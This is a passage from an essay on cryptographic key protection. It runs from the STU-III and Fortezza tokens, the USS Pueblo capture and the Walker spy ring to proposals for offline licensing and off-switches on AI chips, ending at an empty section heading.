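### Coercion and insiders

The card was clearly better than the CIK at resisting copying. On coercion the comparison is closer.

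Either token works normally for an official under threat, but a CIK works only at the right phone, which is probably in an office with colleagues nearby. Somebody who obtains a card and its PIN can use them elsewhere. However, a robber can take a CIK without the owner's cooperation, but to use a card must also get the PIN from the owner.

Neither token required a second person. For some key material, the government had a rule called *two-person integrity*, under which nobody may handle the material alone. It applied to a KSD-64 that contained a Top Secret operational key. But the Department of Defense Security Institute told companies they did not need to apply it to a master CIK for a Top Secret phone, and the Air Force did not require a witness when someone keyed a phone with a seed key, even if the phone would end up with a Top Secret key. This is understandable, because officials might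 have gone back to ordinary phones if the secure ones had taken two people to operate.

Authorized users could misuse either token. A user could sell a copy of a CIK and keep the original, but the buyer would still need access to the phone. A user who could not copy a card would have to hand over the card itself and might have trouble explaining where it was, although lending it for a weekend would be less conspicuous.

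Insiders at the issuer were a greater danger with the cards. The STU-III apparently generated the CIK's number itself, so no one at the NSA ever had it. With Fortezza cards, the certification authority (the office that programmed them) could give a disabled card a new PIN and reactivate it. This helped users who forgot their PINs, but it left little protection against a dishonest employee of that office who got hold of a card. The issuer's ability to make duplicates was a similar risk. The cards made copying harder for nearly everyone, but they required more trust in the issuer.

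### Removable and hard to copy

The KSD-64 and the KSV-21 are both removable, but what is inside them makes the KSD-64 trivial to copy and the KSV-21 very difficult to copy. A copied crypto ignition key (CIK) was of limited use because the STU-III phone accepted only CIKs paired with it and kept changing their passwords. A phone could do both just as well with a token that was never removed.

In 2013 the government began replacing the STE with the vIPer, a phone that has its encryption built in and needs neither a card nor a CIK. It too is approved for Top Secret calls. The change took some time, and the U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) still had an annex on the STE and its KSV-21 card.

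The vIPer phone has no separate key to copy, borrow or leave in a drawer. But users also have no key to take with them when they go home, so the phone itself needs more care. AFTAC, the Air Force center that monitors foreign nuclear tests, requires users to report a lost vIPer immediately.

Removable keys remain in use for other equipment. The KIV-7, a later encryption unit for data links, takes a Datakey CIK with only about a thousand bits of memory, which is enough for a 128-bit number. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a US defense inspection checklist, requires units in the field to remove the key from encryption equipment and keep it separately, unless someone is watching the equipment continuously or it is in a proper safe, vault or secure room. The rule is for equipment that people have to leave unattended, where a removable key is useful even if it is easy to copy.

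## USS Pueblo and the Walker spy ring: captured machines and sold keys

Before the CIK existed, American cipher machines already relied on keys that were kept separate from them. A machine stayed the same for years, but its key changed every day, when operators set it from a printed key list or inserted a new key card. An enemy who captured the machine would still need the key for a given day to read that day's messages.

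Two overlapping cases tested this arrangement. In January 1968 North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, a Navy spy ship with ten cipher machines aboard. By then John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, was selling keys to the Soviet Union, and he and his accomplices continued until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. The officials who assessed the damage from the Pueblo did not know about Walker's spying.

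The KSD-64 dates from 1986, so it played no part in either case.

### What North Korea captured

The Pueblo was off the port of Wonsan, apparently in international waters, when North Korean naval vessels opened fire and boarded it. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, a top secret report that the agency released in 2012, lists one KL-47, which encrypted messages before transmission; two KW-7s, which encrypted teletype traffic during transmission; three KWR-37s, which received the Navy's broadcasts to its ships; and four KG-14s, which worked with the KWR-37s. The Pueblo had no keys for the KG-14s and therefore no use for them.

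The agency considered it highly probable that North Korea could assemble at least one working KW-7, KWR-37 and KG-14 from the surviving parts. It still called the threat to American communications "minimal", because reading messages would also require the keys.

Unfortunately, the ship had keys aboard too, and the crew could not say which of them they had destroyed. The NSA therefore had to assume that North Korea had them all. How much harm this did depended on the month the keys were for:

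| Keys for | What their capture exposed |
|---|---|
| November and December 1967 | Any message that used these keys and that somebody had recorded |
| January 1968 | The same, up to January 24, when an order went out to stop using them |
| February and March 1968 | Nothing on the main machines, because new keys replaced these before they came into use |

Losing the old keys did the most harm, because the United States could replace unused keys but could not take back messages it had already sent. The NSA doubted that North Korea could have recorded enough American traffic to benefit, but the Soviet Union was recording it on a massive scale and might have obtained the keys from North Korea.

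(An expired license for an AI chip would be much less dangerous, because it no longer permits anything. An expired cipher key still decrypts every recorded message that used it.)

The November and December keys should not have been on the ship. The Navy had mailed the Pueblo a list authorizing their destruction, but the Post Office returned it as undeliverable. The rules required the ship's custodian to destroy old keys by the 15th of the following month even if no list arrived. Officials assumed the custodian had done so, so nobody checked which messages from those two months were at risk. About 11 months later, they learned from the crew that the keys had not been destroyed on time.

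Separating keys from machines does not protect messages that have already been decrypted and kept in readable form. According to Mobley (2015), in *Lessons from the Capture of the USS Pueblo*, the ship had received about 8,000 messages over the Navy's intelligence broadcast, and the NSA presumed that North Korea had captured them in readable form.

Other officials thought the loss of the machines was much more serious. *USS Pueblo Captured*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, quotes one evaluation that calls the probable loss of the machines' logic "a major intelligence coup without parallel in modern history".

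These two judgments are compatible. "Minimal" referred to the risk that somebody would use the captured machines to read American messages. The other evaluation was more concerned with what an adversary could learn from American technology. For example, it could learn to build better cipher machines of its own, making it harder for the United States to eavesdrop. Withholding the keys does not prevent an adversary from studying the design of a captured machine.

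### Emergency destruction

The crew had about 30 to 45 minutes to destroy the cipher machines and used hammers and a fire axe. The room was so crowded that nobody could swing a sledgehammer properly. They knocked components off circuit boards and left the pieces on the floor, threw a few boards out of a porthole, and didn't touch the spare parts. One crewman thought the second KW-7 could be made to work again, apart from a plugboard they had smashed.

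The crew also struggled to destroy documents. They tried to burn papers indoors, but the smoke drove them onto the open deck, where North Korean fire mortally wounded one man and injured several others. After that, they largely stopped destroying documents. Two bags of material they had meant to throw overboard were still on the deck when the ship was captured. The NSA could identify only two of the 36 books of key cards as destroyed, and a third as probably destroyed in part.

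By the NSA's estimate, which Mobley reports, perhaps 80 percent of the documents and 95 percent of the cryptologic equipment survived.

Throwing equipment overboard did not fully protect it either. That August, the CIA reported that North Korean divers had recovered equipment the crew threw into the sea, according to *The Cost of Capture* (2025) on Station HYPO, a site on naval codebreaking history.

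The NSA's review blamed poor preparation more than the crew. The ship's emergency plan assigned nobody to the safe that held most of the keys, the people who emptied it did not know what the documents were, and nobody had practiced. The agency concluded that damage to American cryptography would have been negligible if the ship had carried only authorized material and had assigned its crew emergency duties and drilled them.

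That is plausible for the paper keys, since a trained crew with fewer documents might have burned them all in ten minutes, but it seems optimistic for the machines. The same review praises the crew's "concentrated and noteworthy effort" to destroy the machines with the tools and time they had, and that effort mostly failed. A machine that has to be smashed by hand is hard to destroy under fire, even for a well-trained crew.

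The problem came up again 33 years after the Pueblo's capture. On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter over the South China Sea and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew tried to destroy the sensitive material on board but did not destroy all of it. An American review again found that the crew lacked adequate training in emergency destruction.

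### What captors can force out of a crew

The North Koreans held the Pueblo's crew for 335 days and tortured, beat and half-starved them (Prados and Cheevers, *USS Pueblo*, 2014). They interrogated some of the communications technicians as many as 20 times, for hours at a time.

Several men tried to mislead their interrogators. One drew a simplified diagram of the KW-7 with errors and deliberate gaps. The interrogators didn't notice the errors at first, but an electronics expert later went through them with him and told him to draw a better diagram. When the crewman claimed to have a poor memory, the expert produced the relevant pages of the captured manual and asked him to explain them.

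The NSA estimated that the interrogations saved North Korea three to six months of technical analysis. By studying the captured machines or manuals, North Korea could eventually have learned everything the technicians revealed. The crew could not have revealed the replacement keys for February, even under torture, because the United States issued them after the capture.

The Hainan crew had a much easier time. China questioned the 24 Americans, released them after 11 days, and returned the aircraft in pieces that summer. But as with the Pueblo, the equipment and its operators were captured together, so a token in an operator's pocket would not have protected the equipment on either craft for long. The STU-III rule that an official could safely carry the CIK home assumed that an intruder would reach the phone while the official was elsewhere.

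American nuclear weapons policy applies the same principle more strictly. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, installed on American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were deployed with allied forces. The people guarding such a weapon normally cannot give the code to a foreign army or a mutinous colleague, because they do not have it. It has to come from a higher authority. If it fails to arrive, legitimate users cannot use the weapon either. For much of the Cold War, the US Navy did not have these locks on its missile submarines, which might have been out of contact in a war.

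### The keys that Walker sold

Walker and Jerry Whitworth, a friend he recruited, were Navy communications specialists whose jobs gave them access to the keys they sold. According to *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997), a US Navy captain's article for the CIA, Walker supplied the Soviet Union from at least 1967 until he left the Navy in 1976. He then continued through Whitworth. Walker's brother and son also joined the ring.

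Whitworth was a senior chief radioman with 21 years in the Navy. His posts at sea and ashore gave him access to a broad range of sensitive communications, according to *Whitworth Spy Trial to Open*, a press report on his indictment. The most sensitive material he allegedly passed on was key lists and key cards, and the government said he received more than $332,000. Judge Boochever's appeals court opinion dates the alleged sales, made through Walker, to between 1975 and 1984.

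Whitworth admitted stealing cryptographic information but denied knowing where it went, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Spy's Long Sentence Upheld*. The court found ample evidence that he knew and upheld his 365-year sentence. Walker pleaded guilty and received a life sentence.

A month after the arrests, the Navy's top admiral said the Navy had the problem "bounded". Later that year a KGB defector, Vitaly Yurchenko, told the FBI that Walker's information had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. Smith thinks the Soviets could have read far more, but that many of the messages were probably months old by the time they could be read. Smith considers the worst damage to be what the Soviet Navy learned from the messages about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons.

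#### Why nobody noticed

*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reprints the abstract of a thesis by Laura Heath, an Army major, on why the Navy's system was so defenseless against one sailor. Heath concluded that far too many people had access to the keys and that the Navy's audits could not have detected illicit copying, even in theory.

Counting key cards can reveal that one was stolen, but not that one was copied. The cards on the Pueblo came in books of 34. If a custodian copied all 34 and put the book back in the safe, an auditor would count 34 cards and find nothing wrong. Walker was selling information, so he could sell the keys and still have the cards.

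Smith, by contrast, argues that the NSA's procedures for handling keys would have been adequate if everyone had followed them. Heath seems to be right about copying, since a custodian who follows every rule for storing and counting the cards can still copy them. Smith has a better case on vetting, because background investigations were supposed to keep people like Walker away from the keys, and Heath also found that these investigations were cursory and often late.

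Navy veterans who commented on an earlier post by Schneier (2005) were scathing about Heath's thesis, mainly because it names the KW-7 as the fleet broadcast machine. They are right that this is a mistake, since the Pueblo inventory shows that the machine was the KWR-37. But the mistake barely weakens Heath's argument, because both machines got their keys from printed material that one person could copy.

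Soviet ships kept turning up in the right place to watch American exercises, and Rich Haver, a naval intelligence analyst, had suspected since the early 1970s that something was wrong. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines. Smith suggests that the NSA may have been biased against believing its own systems had failed, and compares this to Germany's faith in the Enigma machine during the Second World War. Heath's thesis, as quoted by one of Schneier's readers, credits the ring's discovery entirely to Walker's former wife, who reported him to the FBI.

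Changing the keys more often would not have helped, because Walker and Whitworth received the new ones as part of their jobs. Smith points out that even completely new cipher systems, introduced at staggering expense, would have gone straight to the Soviets while the two men were in place. The STU-III's compromised key list would not have helped against an unsuspected thief either.

### Whether the machines and the keys came together

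The Soviet Union certainly had Walker's keys. Whether it used the Pueblo's machines to exploit them is less clear.

Prados and Cheevers note that a North Korean aircraft flew almost 800 pounds of cargo to Moscow within days of the capture. American officials speculated that the cargo came from the ship. Mobley says only that the captured hardware "might be married up" with the keys Walker was providing.

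One theory is that North Korea seized the *Pueblo* at the Soviet Union's behest to obtain a working KW-7. Christensen's *Review of Act of War* describes a 1999 television documentary that reached this conclusion. The documentary relied on an interview with Oleg Kalugin, a former senior KGB officer, and its conclusion astonished the ship's crew.

One officer's account, given three decades later, is weak evidence that the Soviet Union was involved in the Pueblo's capture. An American intelligence memorandum written five days after the capture judged that North Korea had apparently acted independently, and the Soviet Union later gave some help in getting the crew released. The KGB did have a possible motive, because by January 1968 it had a source of keys and could have used a machine to go with them. Some of President Johnson's advisers also suspected Soviet involvement at the time.

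The Soviets may not have needed the ship. The NSA's assessment implies that the maintenance manuals alone would eventually have revealed how the machines worked, and a spy can copy a manual. Modifications could also make a captured machine out of date. According to Station HYPO, so many units relied on the KW-7 that the NSA modified it and kept it in service after the capture, trusting the daily key changes to keep it secure. A reader discussing Heath's thesis on Schneier's site wrote that the Soviets obtained the instructions for such modifications and could keep their own equipment current.

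If so, the separation between machine and key was weaker than the NSA thought. Its reassuring conclusion in 1969 assumed that an enemy who got one would have no easy way to get the other. The agency recognized that someone might obtain the keys but called this unlikely. It also predicted that communist countries would try harder to steal them, because documents captured on the Pueblo described how the Navy distributed them. When the agency wrote this, the Soviets had already been buying keys for at least a year.

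A split secret protects against insiders only if different people hold the two parts. Walker had access to the keys, and the machines were standard equipment in the offices where he worked.

### Two people for some keys, one for others

After Walker's arrest, the Navy tightened its rules on who could handle keys alone. A retired Navy cryptologist, in a comment on Schneier's blog, recalls that key material was kept in a safe within a safe. Half the staff had the combination to the outer safe and half had the combination to the inner one, so someone from each group had to be available at all times, which he calls a scheduling nightmare. This is one person's memory, but it describes two-person integrity well.

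The rule addresses the weakness Heath identified. An audit cannot detect copying afterwards, but a second person in the room might see it happen or deter the first person from trying. The rule fails if the two people collude. Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son, so he could find accomplices, but he would have needed one with the right access in the right office.

The STU-III's rules required two-person integrity for a Top Secret operational key but not for a master CIK. According to the Department of Defense Security Institute, once the custodian had signed for the operational key, both people had to put it into two-person storage immediately.

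The exemption has some logic. An operational key on a KSD-64 is like one of Walker's key cards because anyone who obtains it can load it into a suitable phone, whereas a master CIK is useful only with the phone it belongs to. But under the exemption, one trusted employee with a master CIK and access to the phone could make more CIKs without a witness.

The system also divided the job of managing keys into three roles:

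- The *command authority* decided how the organization's name would appear on other people's phones. This person also appointed the user representative and set limits on which keys the representative could order.
- The *user representative* ordered keys from the key management center.
- The *COMSEC custodian* received the keys, stored them, kept the records and issued them to users. (COMSEC is short for communications security.)

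This is a reasonable check on a dishonest insider if three different people are involved. One orders the key, another receives it, and a third limits what the first can order. The center also mailed confirmations of appointments and orders, partly to expose unauthorized ones.

In a small organization, however, one person could hold all three roles, ordering the keys, signing for them and opening the letters that were supposed to expose a false order. The company still had to approve the command authority's appointment at the corporate level, and a Top Secret operational key still required a second person, but otherwise the duties were divided only on paper. The Institute presumably allowed this because a contractor with five employees could not spare three of them to manage a telephone's keys. People designing quorum rules for AI chip licenses will be tempted to make the same exception whenever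 the people who should be checking each other are expensive or hard to find.

### What a crypto ignition key could have limited

If the Pueblo's machines had used CIKs, the clearest benefit would have come in the last few minutes. The crew kept a radio link to Japan open during the attack, and the second KW-7 was the last thing in the cipher room that they tried to destroy. By then the North Koreans had boarded, and the crew could not find a sledgehammer or a fire axe. With a CIK, they could have kept transmitting until the boarders reached the door, then pulled it out and destroyed it. If the CIK held half of a split secret, the cryptographic key inside the machine would then have been unreadable.

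Someone would still have had to destroy the CIK thoroughly or discard it where divers would not find it, but this is easier with a small plastic key than with a cabinet full of electronics.

A CIK would not have protected the decrypted messages, the design of the machines, or the five months of keys in the ship's safes. Those keys were the main danger to American messages.

A CIK would have been almost useless against Walker and Whitworth. It protects keys already loaded into a machine, and they copied the keys before anyone loaded them. As authorized users, they would have had CIKs anyway.

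The better defense against Walker was to stop printing keys. David Winters, another commenter on Schneier's site, says he helped defeat such threats by replacing the old methods of producing and distributing keys. He points to over-the-air rekeying, which sends new keys to machines by encrypted radio. He may overstate the importance of his own work, but the reasoning is sound, because a custodian who never sees a key cannot easily copy it.

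The STU-III applied the same idea by receiving its keys over the telephone and using a new key for every call. A dishonest official could still repeat what he heard or lend somebody his CIK, but he could not help a foreign government decrypt a month of other people's recorded calls.

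## Offline licensing: signed licenses in place of a physical key

The STU-III received its operational key over the telephone line. Under proposals for licensing AI chips, the authorization would similarly arrive as a message, so nobody would have a physical key to insert, take home or lose.

Two American reports proposed the idea in January 2024. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) called for "operating licenses" on data center AI chips. Each chip would have a security module, a protected component that blocks the chip from working without an up-to-date license from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS compared this to the product licenses that unlock commercial software.

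The other report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, called the approach *offline licensing* because the chip does not need an internet connection. In O'Gara and colleagues' summary, any such scheme has a license that allows a certain amount of work, a meter that counts the work done, and a "throttling action" that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out.

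In RAND's version, according to Ansari, a chip without a valid license would run at 1 percent of its normal performance. This disrupts a legitimate user less than a complete stop, but a smuggler with 100,000 chips would still have the equivalent of 1,000 running at full speed.

RAND noted a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which let customers buy licenses to switch on extra features of a processor they already had. Shilov, in *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*, doubts that it ever became popular and treats the archiving of its code in November 2025 as a sign that Intel has given up on it. On Demand is evidence that a chip can check a license, but not that the check would survive a serious attack, since free processor features would not justify spending a billion dollars on one.

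CNAS estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years of work, mainly to protect the hardware against tampering. It also wanted a way to track who owns the chips, with inspections where necessary.

### No removable token

No published proposal appears to require a removable token to run an AI accelerator. The closest is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" for AI chips and mentions that a license could arrive "via physical media". Petrie also suggests carrying licenses on storage devices in an emergency.

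In both cases the object only delivers the license, and the chip does not need the object afterwards. A memory stick in this role would resemble a KSD-64 used as a fill device rather than as a CIK.

The comparison between AI chip licenses and the CIK is therefore an analogy. Nobody has proposed an actual CIK for AI chips, because a holder whom the lock was meant to restrain would leave the token plugged in. Someone other than the holder has to control the authorization, and it has to expire regularly.

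### The firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version of offline licensing that could be ready quickly. *Firmware* is the built-in software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. Manufacturers can update it, so this design could in principle work on chips they have already sold.

Each license is a small file that a regulator has signed. It identifies one chip, has a license number, and allows a certain number of clock cycles, which are the ticks of the chip's internal clock. When the chip starts up, or uses up its current allowance, it does the following:

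1. It looks in its memory for a license and checks that the license is for this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for instance), and that the signature is genuine.
2. If no license passes, it displays an error message asking for one and does no computing.
3. If a license passes, it records the license number as used and then adds the allowance to its meter.
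4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

The order within step 3 is sensible because if the power fails halfway through, the holder loses a license instead of getting to use it twice.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A chip that runs at 1.5 GHz completes 1.5 billion cycles per second, so the license lasts

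10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 667,000 seconds, or about 7.7 days.

Running the chip at half speed would make the license last twice as long, but the chip would do roughly the same total work.

Besides clock cycles, a meter could count elapsed time, energy, multiplications or data moved to and from memory, among other quantities listed in the RAND report. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the goal is only to turn chips on or off, regardless of what they are computing. A chip probably has several clocks, so it could compare them to detect tampering with one. This would deter tampering only if a mismatch carried a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current allowance.

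#### What the chip must already have

The design requires the chip to run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Otherwise, the holder could install a version without the license check. The chip also needs *rollback protection*, which stops the holder from going back to an older version that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. A counter that can only go up records the oldest version allowed. If licensing arrives in version 5 and the counter is at 5, the chip will not run version 4.

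Finally, the chip needs permanent memory that the holder cannot alter, to store its identity and the number of each used license. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions signed firmware and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the H100 must have some secure memory, since it has to store the rollback counter, but could not tell how much is free.

On this basis, Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Licensing could then reach both new and existing chips within a year, but more than two years later it remains a proposal.

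Updating existing chips is of limited use against smuggling, because someone has to install the update. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures would work on companies that buy their chips openly, but a smuggler who already has H100s has no warranty to lose and would leave the old firmware in place.

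### How long a license should last

A short license lets the issuer stop a chip soon after something goes wrong, but somebody has to produce and deliver more licenses, and the chip has to record more of them as used. The most secure way Petrie found to record a used license is to blow fuses on the chip, which cannot be restored. A chip might have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare.

The table assumes that a chip runs continuously for five years:

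| Each license lasts | Licenses per chip in five years | Licenses per day for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,826 | 100,000 |
| 7.7 days | 237 | 13,000 |
| 18 days | 100 | 5,500 |
| 6 months | 10 | 550 |

If each license uses up one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out of them in less than five years on 7.7-day licenses. For the fuses to last five years, each license would have to run for at least 18 days.

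The six-month figure comes from *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk by Bill Foster (2025), a US congressman and physicist. Foster describes a chip that checks a trusted timer whenever it starts up and will not start if its license has expired.

A six-month license term might be short enough to discourage smuggling, since few people would pay full price for a chip that could stop working that soon. But it is much too long for an emergency in which governments want to halt a dangerous kind of AI development, because the chips would keep running for three months on average after the issuer stopped renewing licenses, and some would run for nearly six.

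Even with short licenses, a holder might save up unused ones in case the issuer later stops supplying them. Petrie suggests that the regulator could require attestation before sending more, meaning a signed report from the chip showing that it had used its earlier licenses.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

The firmware design has a few critical parts, and an attacker who defeats one of them might unlock the whole chip. Petrie's later off-switch design builds thousands of copies of the license check into the chip's circuits.

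Each copy, called a *security block*, performs a simple but necessary part of the chip's work. One block might add numbers, while another might direct data to the left if its address starts with 0 and to the right if it starts with 1. A block without current authorization stops performing its function, and the chip's overall computation comes out wrong.

A block gets its authorization like this:

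1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a *nonce*, and the chip's owner passes it to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for that particular nonce and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature using a public key that is part of its wiring. If the license is valid, the block increases its allowance.
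5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero, the block stops working.

In offline licensing, the chip sends a nonce, a number used only once, and the issuer signs it. An old reply can't be reused because the next nonce will be different. Fortezza-type cards could prove themselves in a similar way, except that the card signed the number it was sent.

#### Could a nonce repeat?

An old license would work again if a block happened to generate the same nonce. Petrie estimates the chance of this by supposing that a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and that every block uses two licenses a day for five years. The total number of licenses is

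1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10<sup>12</sup>.

The paper prints this as 36 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is about ten times too high, but the mistake doesn't affect its conclusion. There are 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any of the old licenses is about 1 in 10<sup>26</sup>. If all billion blocks generated a new nonce every second for another five years, the chance of any match with those licenses would be about 1 in 600 million.

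These odds depend on the nonces being truly random. As a safeguard, Petrie suggests XORing the output of several random sources. The result is unpredictable if the sources are independent and at least one of them is unpredictable.

#### The size of a block

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator might need only 70 more transistors. Petrie rounds the total up to 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

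Ansari considers 40,000 transistors barely enough for a block, because it also needs protection against deliberately induced errors and against leaking information through its power use. The criticism is reasonable, but blocks four times as large would still take up only 2 percent of the chip. The harder problem may be fitting thousands of blocks into the layout of a very fast processor, which Petrie acknowledges could complicate the design. The layout must also leave no useful path through the chip that avoids the blocks.

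#### Why use so many?

Petrie argues that thousands of blocks force an attacker to succeed every time, whereas attackers of computer systems usually have to succeed only once. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of disabling any one block without damaging the circuits next to it, and has to disable all 1,000 blocks on a chip, the chance of success is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000.

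This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the block has a design flaw, all 1,000 copies have it, and an attacker who finds it may be able to defeat them all in the same way.

Petrie therefore proposes putting several kinds of block on each chip. One would replace the random number with a counter in permanent memory, and another would use a secret key shared with the issuer.

A third kind of block would use no cryptography. It would store 10,000 secret bits, which the issuer also knows, and each license would have to contain whichever 50 bits the block requested. With roughly 100 licenses over five years, the issuer would reveal at most 5,000 of the bits. Somebody who had kept every old license would know about half of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25, which have 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) possible values. If the block allowed one guess per second,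 trying them all to get one month's license would take just over a year.

In the main design, the chip contains no secret to steal. Licenses that rely on a secret shared between the chip and the issuer lose that advantage. Petrie would limit the damage from a theft by giving each block a different secret.

### What happens to a copied license

Anyone can copy a license file, but both designs make the copies nearly useless. In the firmware design, a license works only on the chip it names, and only until that chip has recorded the license's number. In the off-switch design, a license works only on the block whose current nonce it matches, and that block uses a new nonce for the next license.

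Signed licenses protect against copying better than the STU-III's changing password, which allowed a copied CIK to be used until the owner next made a secure call. A thief who copied an unused license could use it only on the intended chip, and only before the owner did. The chip would still do only the work that one license allows.

The firmware design depends on its record of used licenses. If a holder could restore the chip's memory to an earlier state, the chip would accept a used license again. Signing the record wouldn't prevent this, because the earlier record would also have a valid signature. A blown fuse is safer because nobody can restore it. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggested that the chip send the regulator a request containing random data each time it starts. The off-switch paper later made this its main method.

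The firmware design also depends on the chip's identity. The chip's identifying number can be public, as long as nobody can change it. Attestation also requires secrecy, because the chip signs its reports with its own private key, which the holder must not be able to read. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract keys from a chip. They propose recognizing each GPU by a "fingerprint" of its hardware, a method that was up to 100 percent accurate in small-scale tests. Their aim is to verify where chips are, but key extraction is also a problem for an issuer who uses attestation to detect hoarded licenses.

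### The issuer's signing key

If copying licenses is useless and forging them is too hard, an attacker's obvious target is the issuer's private signing key.

A thief with the signing key would be more dangerous than Walker in one respect. The Navy changed its cipher keys every day, so Walker had to keep supplying new ones. In the off-switch design, the matching public key is wired into the chip, so a stolen signing key would work for as long as the chips did. In the firmware design, the manufacturer could replace the public key through an update, but a chip holder with forged licenses would have good reason not to install it.

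#### Requiring several signatures

Petrie's firmware paper suggests requiring several regulators, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, to sign each license. In Foster's example, six countries that control essential steps in chip production would each have a key, and any four could issue a license. Chip owners would then not depend on a single government, which they might distrust or which might not survive a war.

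The number of signatures required determines both how hard it is to misuse the system and how easy it is to block it:

| Signatures required from six countries | Keys a thief must steal | Countries that can block licenses by refusing together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 |

Requiring all six countries to sign would give the best protection against theft, but any one country could then stop everyone's chips, whether by choice, under pressure or because it had lost its key. Requiring four seems a reasonable compromise if the countries are independent. If three of them usually follow a fourth, that fourth country effectively controls the licenses.

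A quorum is also hard to apply to so many licenses. Under the assumptions in Petrie's calculation, the issuer would sign 2 billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 per second. Officials could not review each one, so computers would have to sign them automatically, presumably using a list of approved chips. The members of the quorum would, in effect, be approving the list. A dishonest insider who could add chips to the list could get them licensed without stealing a key.

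#### Storing and dividing the keys

Petrie also recommends keeping the signing keys in hardware security modules, which are protected devices that sign messages without revealing the key, much as the Fortezza card did. These modules make the key hard to copy but help less against an insider with permission to submit licenses for signing, because they will sign fraudulent licenses too.

Another recommendation is to use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key does not unlock them all. If a million chips were split into 100 batches, a stolen key would unlock 10,000. Petrie aims to prevent unauthorized use at that scale, so the batches would have to be smaller. The issuer would also have to store the keys separately, since a thief who found them all in one place could unlock every chip.

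#### The manufacturer's key

In the firmware design, the manufacturer's signing key matters at least as much as the regulator's. The manufacturer signs the firmware, which contains both the license check and the regulator's public key, so anyone who could sign firmware could remove the check. Even if six countries guarded their licensing keys perfectly, they could lose control of the chips because of one dishonest employee at the manufacturer. Petrie recognizes the danger that such an employee might leak the key or insert a back door.

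Petrie also argues that the manufacturer should not decide who gets licenses, because it might approve customers to avoid the bad publicity of refusing them. The manufacturer could still distribute licenses that the regulator had signed. The STU-III's rules divided the work in a somewhat similar way, with one person ordering a key and another receiving it.

The off-switch is in the circuits, so new firmware can't remove it. To defeat it, an insider would have to tamper with the chip's design or manufacture. To detect tampering, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. A change to the design would appear in every chip, so a small sample should be enough if the examiners can recognize the change.

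#### Threats against the holder's staff

Nobody at a data center has the signing key, so nobody there can be forced to reveal it. An armed group that seized the building could use the chips until their allowances ran out. If the group unplugged the chips to take them away, the chips would lose their current allowance at once in either design. The group would then need new licenses, or any unused ones the owner had stored for the firmware version.

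The group could also force the staff to keep requesting licenses as usual, and the issuer would keep approving them until someone raised the alarm. The issuer would also keep approving licenses for a company that secretly started using its chips for a forbidden project. The license check can enforce the issuer's decision, but the issuer has to learn of the misuse some other way.

### When licenses do not arrive

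A chip that stops without permission will also stop when its owner has done nothing wrong and the license is merely late.

The worst case would be losing every copy of the signing key, which would make the chips that depend on it permanently unusable. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several parts of the world, although each backup gives thieves another target. A four-of-six quorum helps because it still works after two keys are completely lost.

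Interrupted communication is more likely. Petrie suggests that licenses last for days, which would give the owner time to restore the connection or arrange another, such as a satellite link.

This works only while the chips stay on, because a security block's allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. A data center recovering from a blackout would need new licenses for all its chips before it could use them, even if the old licenses had several days left. If the blackout had also disrupted communications, the owner might have to rely on couriers to carry the new nonces to the issuer and bring the licenses back.

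Restarting after a blackout is easier with the firmware design, because an owner can store several unused licenses on the chip and start again without contacting anyone. The rest of the current license is still lost, so restarting a chip one day into a 7.7-day license loses 6.7 days of use. Stored licenses would also let a dishonest owner keep using the chip after the regulator had ordered a halt. The off-switch design prevents this hoarding because nobody can obtain a license for a nonce that the block has not yet generated, but this makes every restart depend on the issuer.

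Some data centers have no internet connection, to protect valuable information such as AI models, and their owners may be unhappy about regularly sending data out. Petrie puts the nonces at about 10 kilobytes per request, which is tiny, but random numbers are hard to tell from encrypted data, so the owner would have to trust that the chip was sending only nonces. Owners would also have to trust the blocks, since a faulty one could disable a chip with a valid license.

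### How ready the designs are

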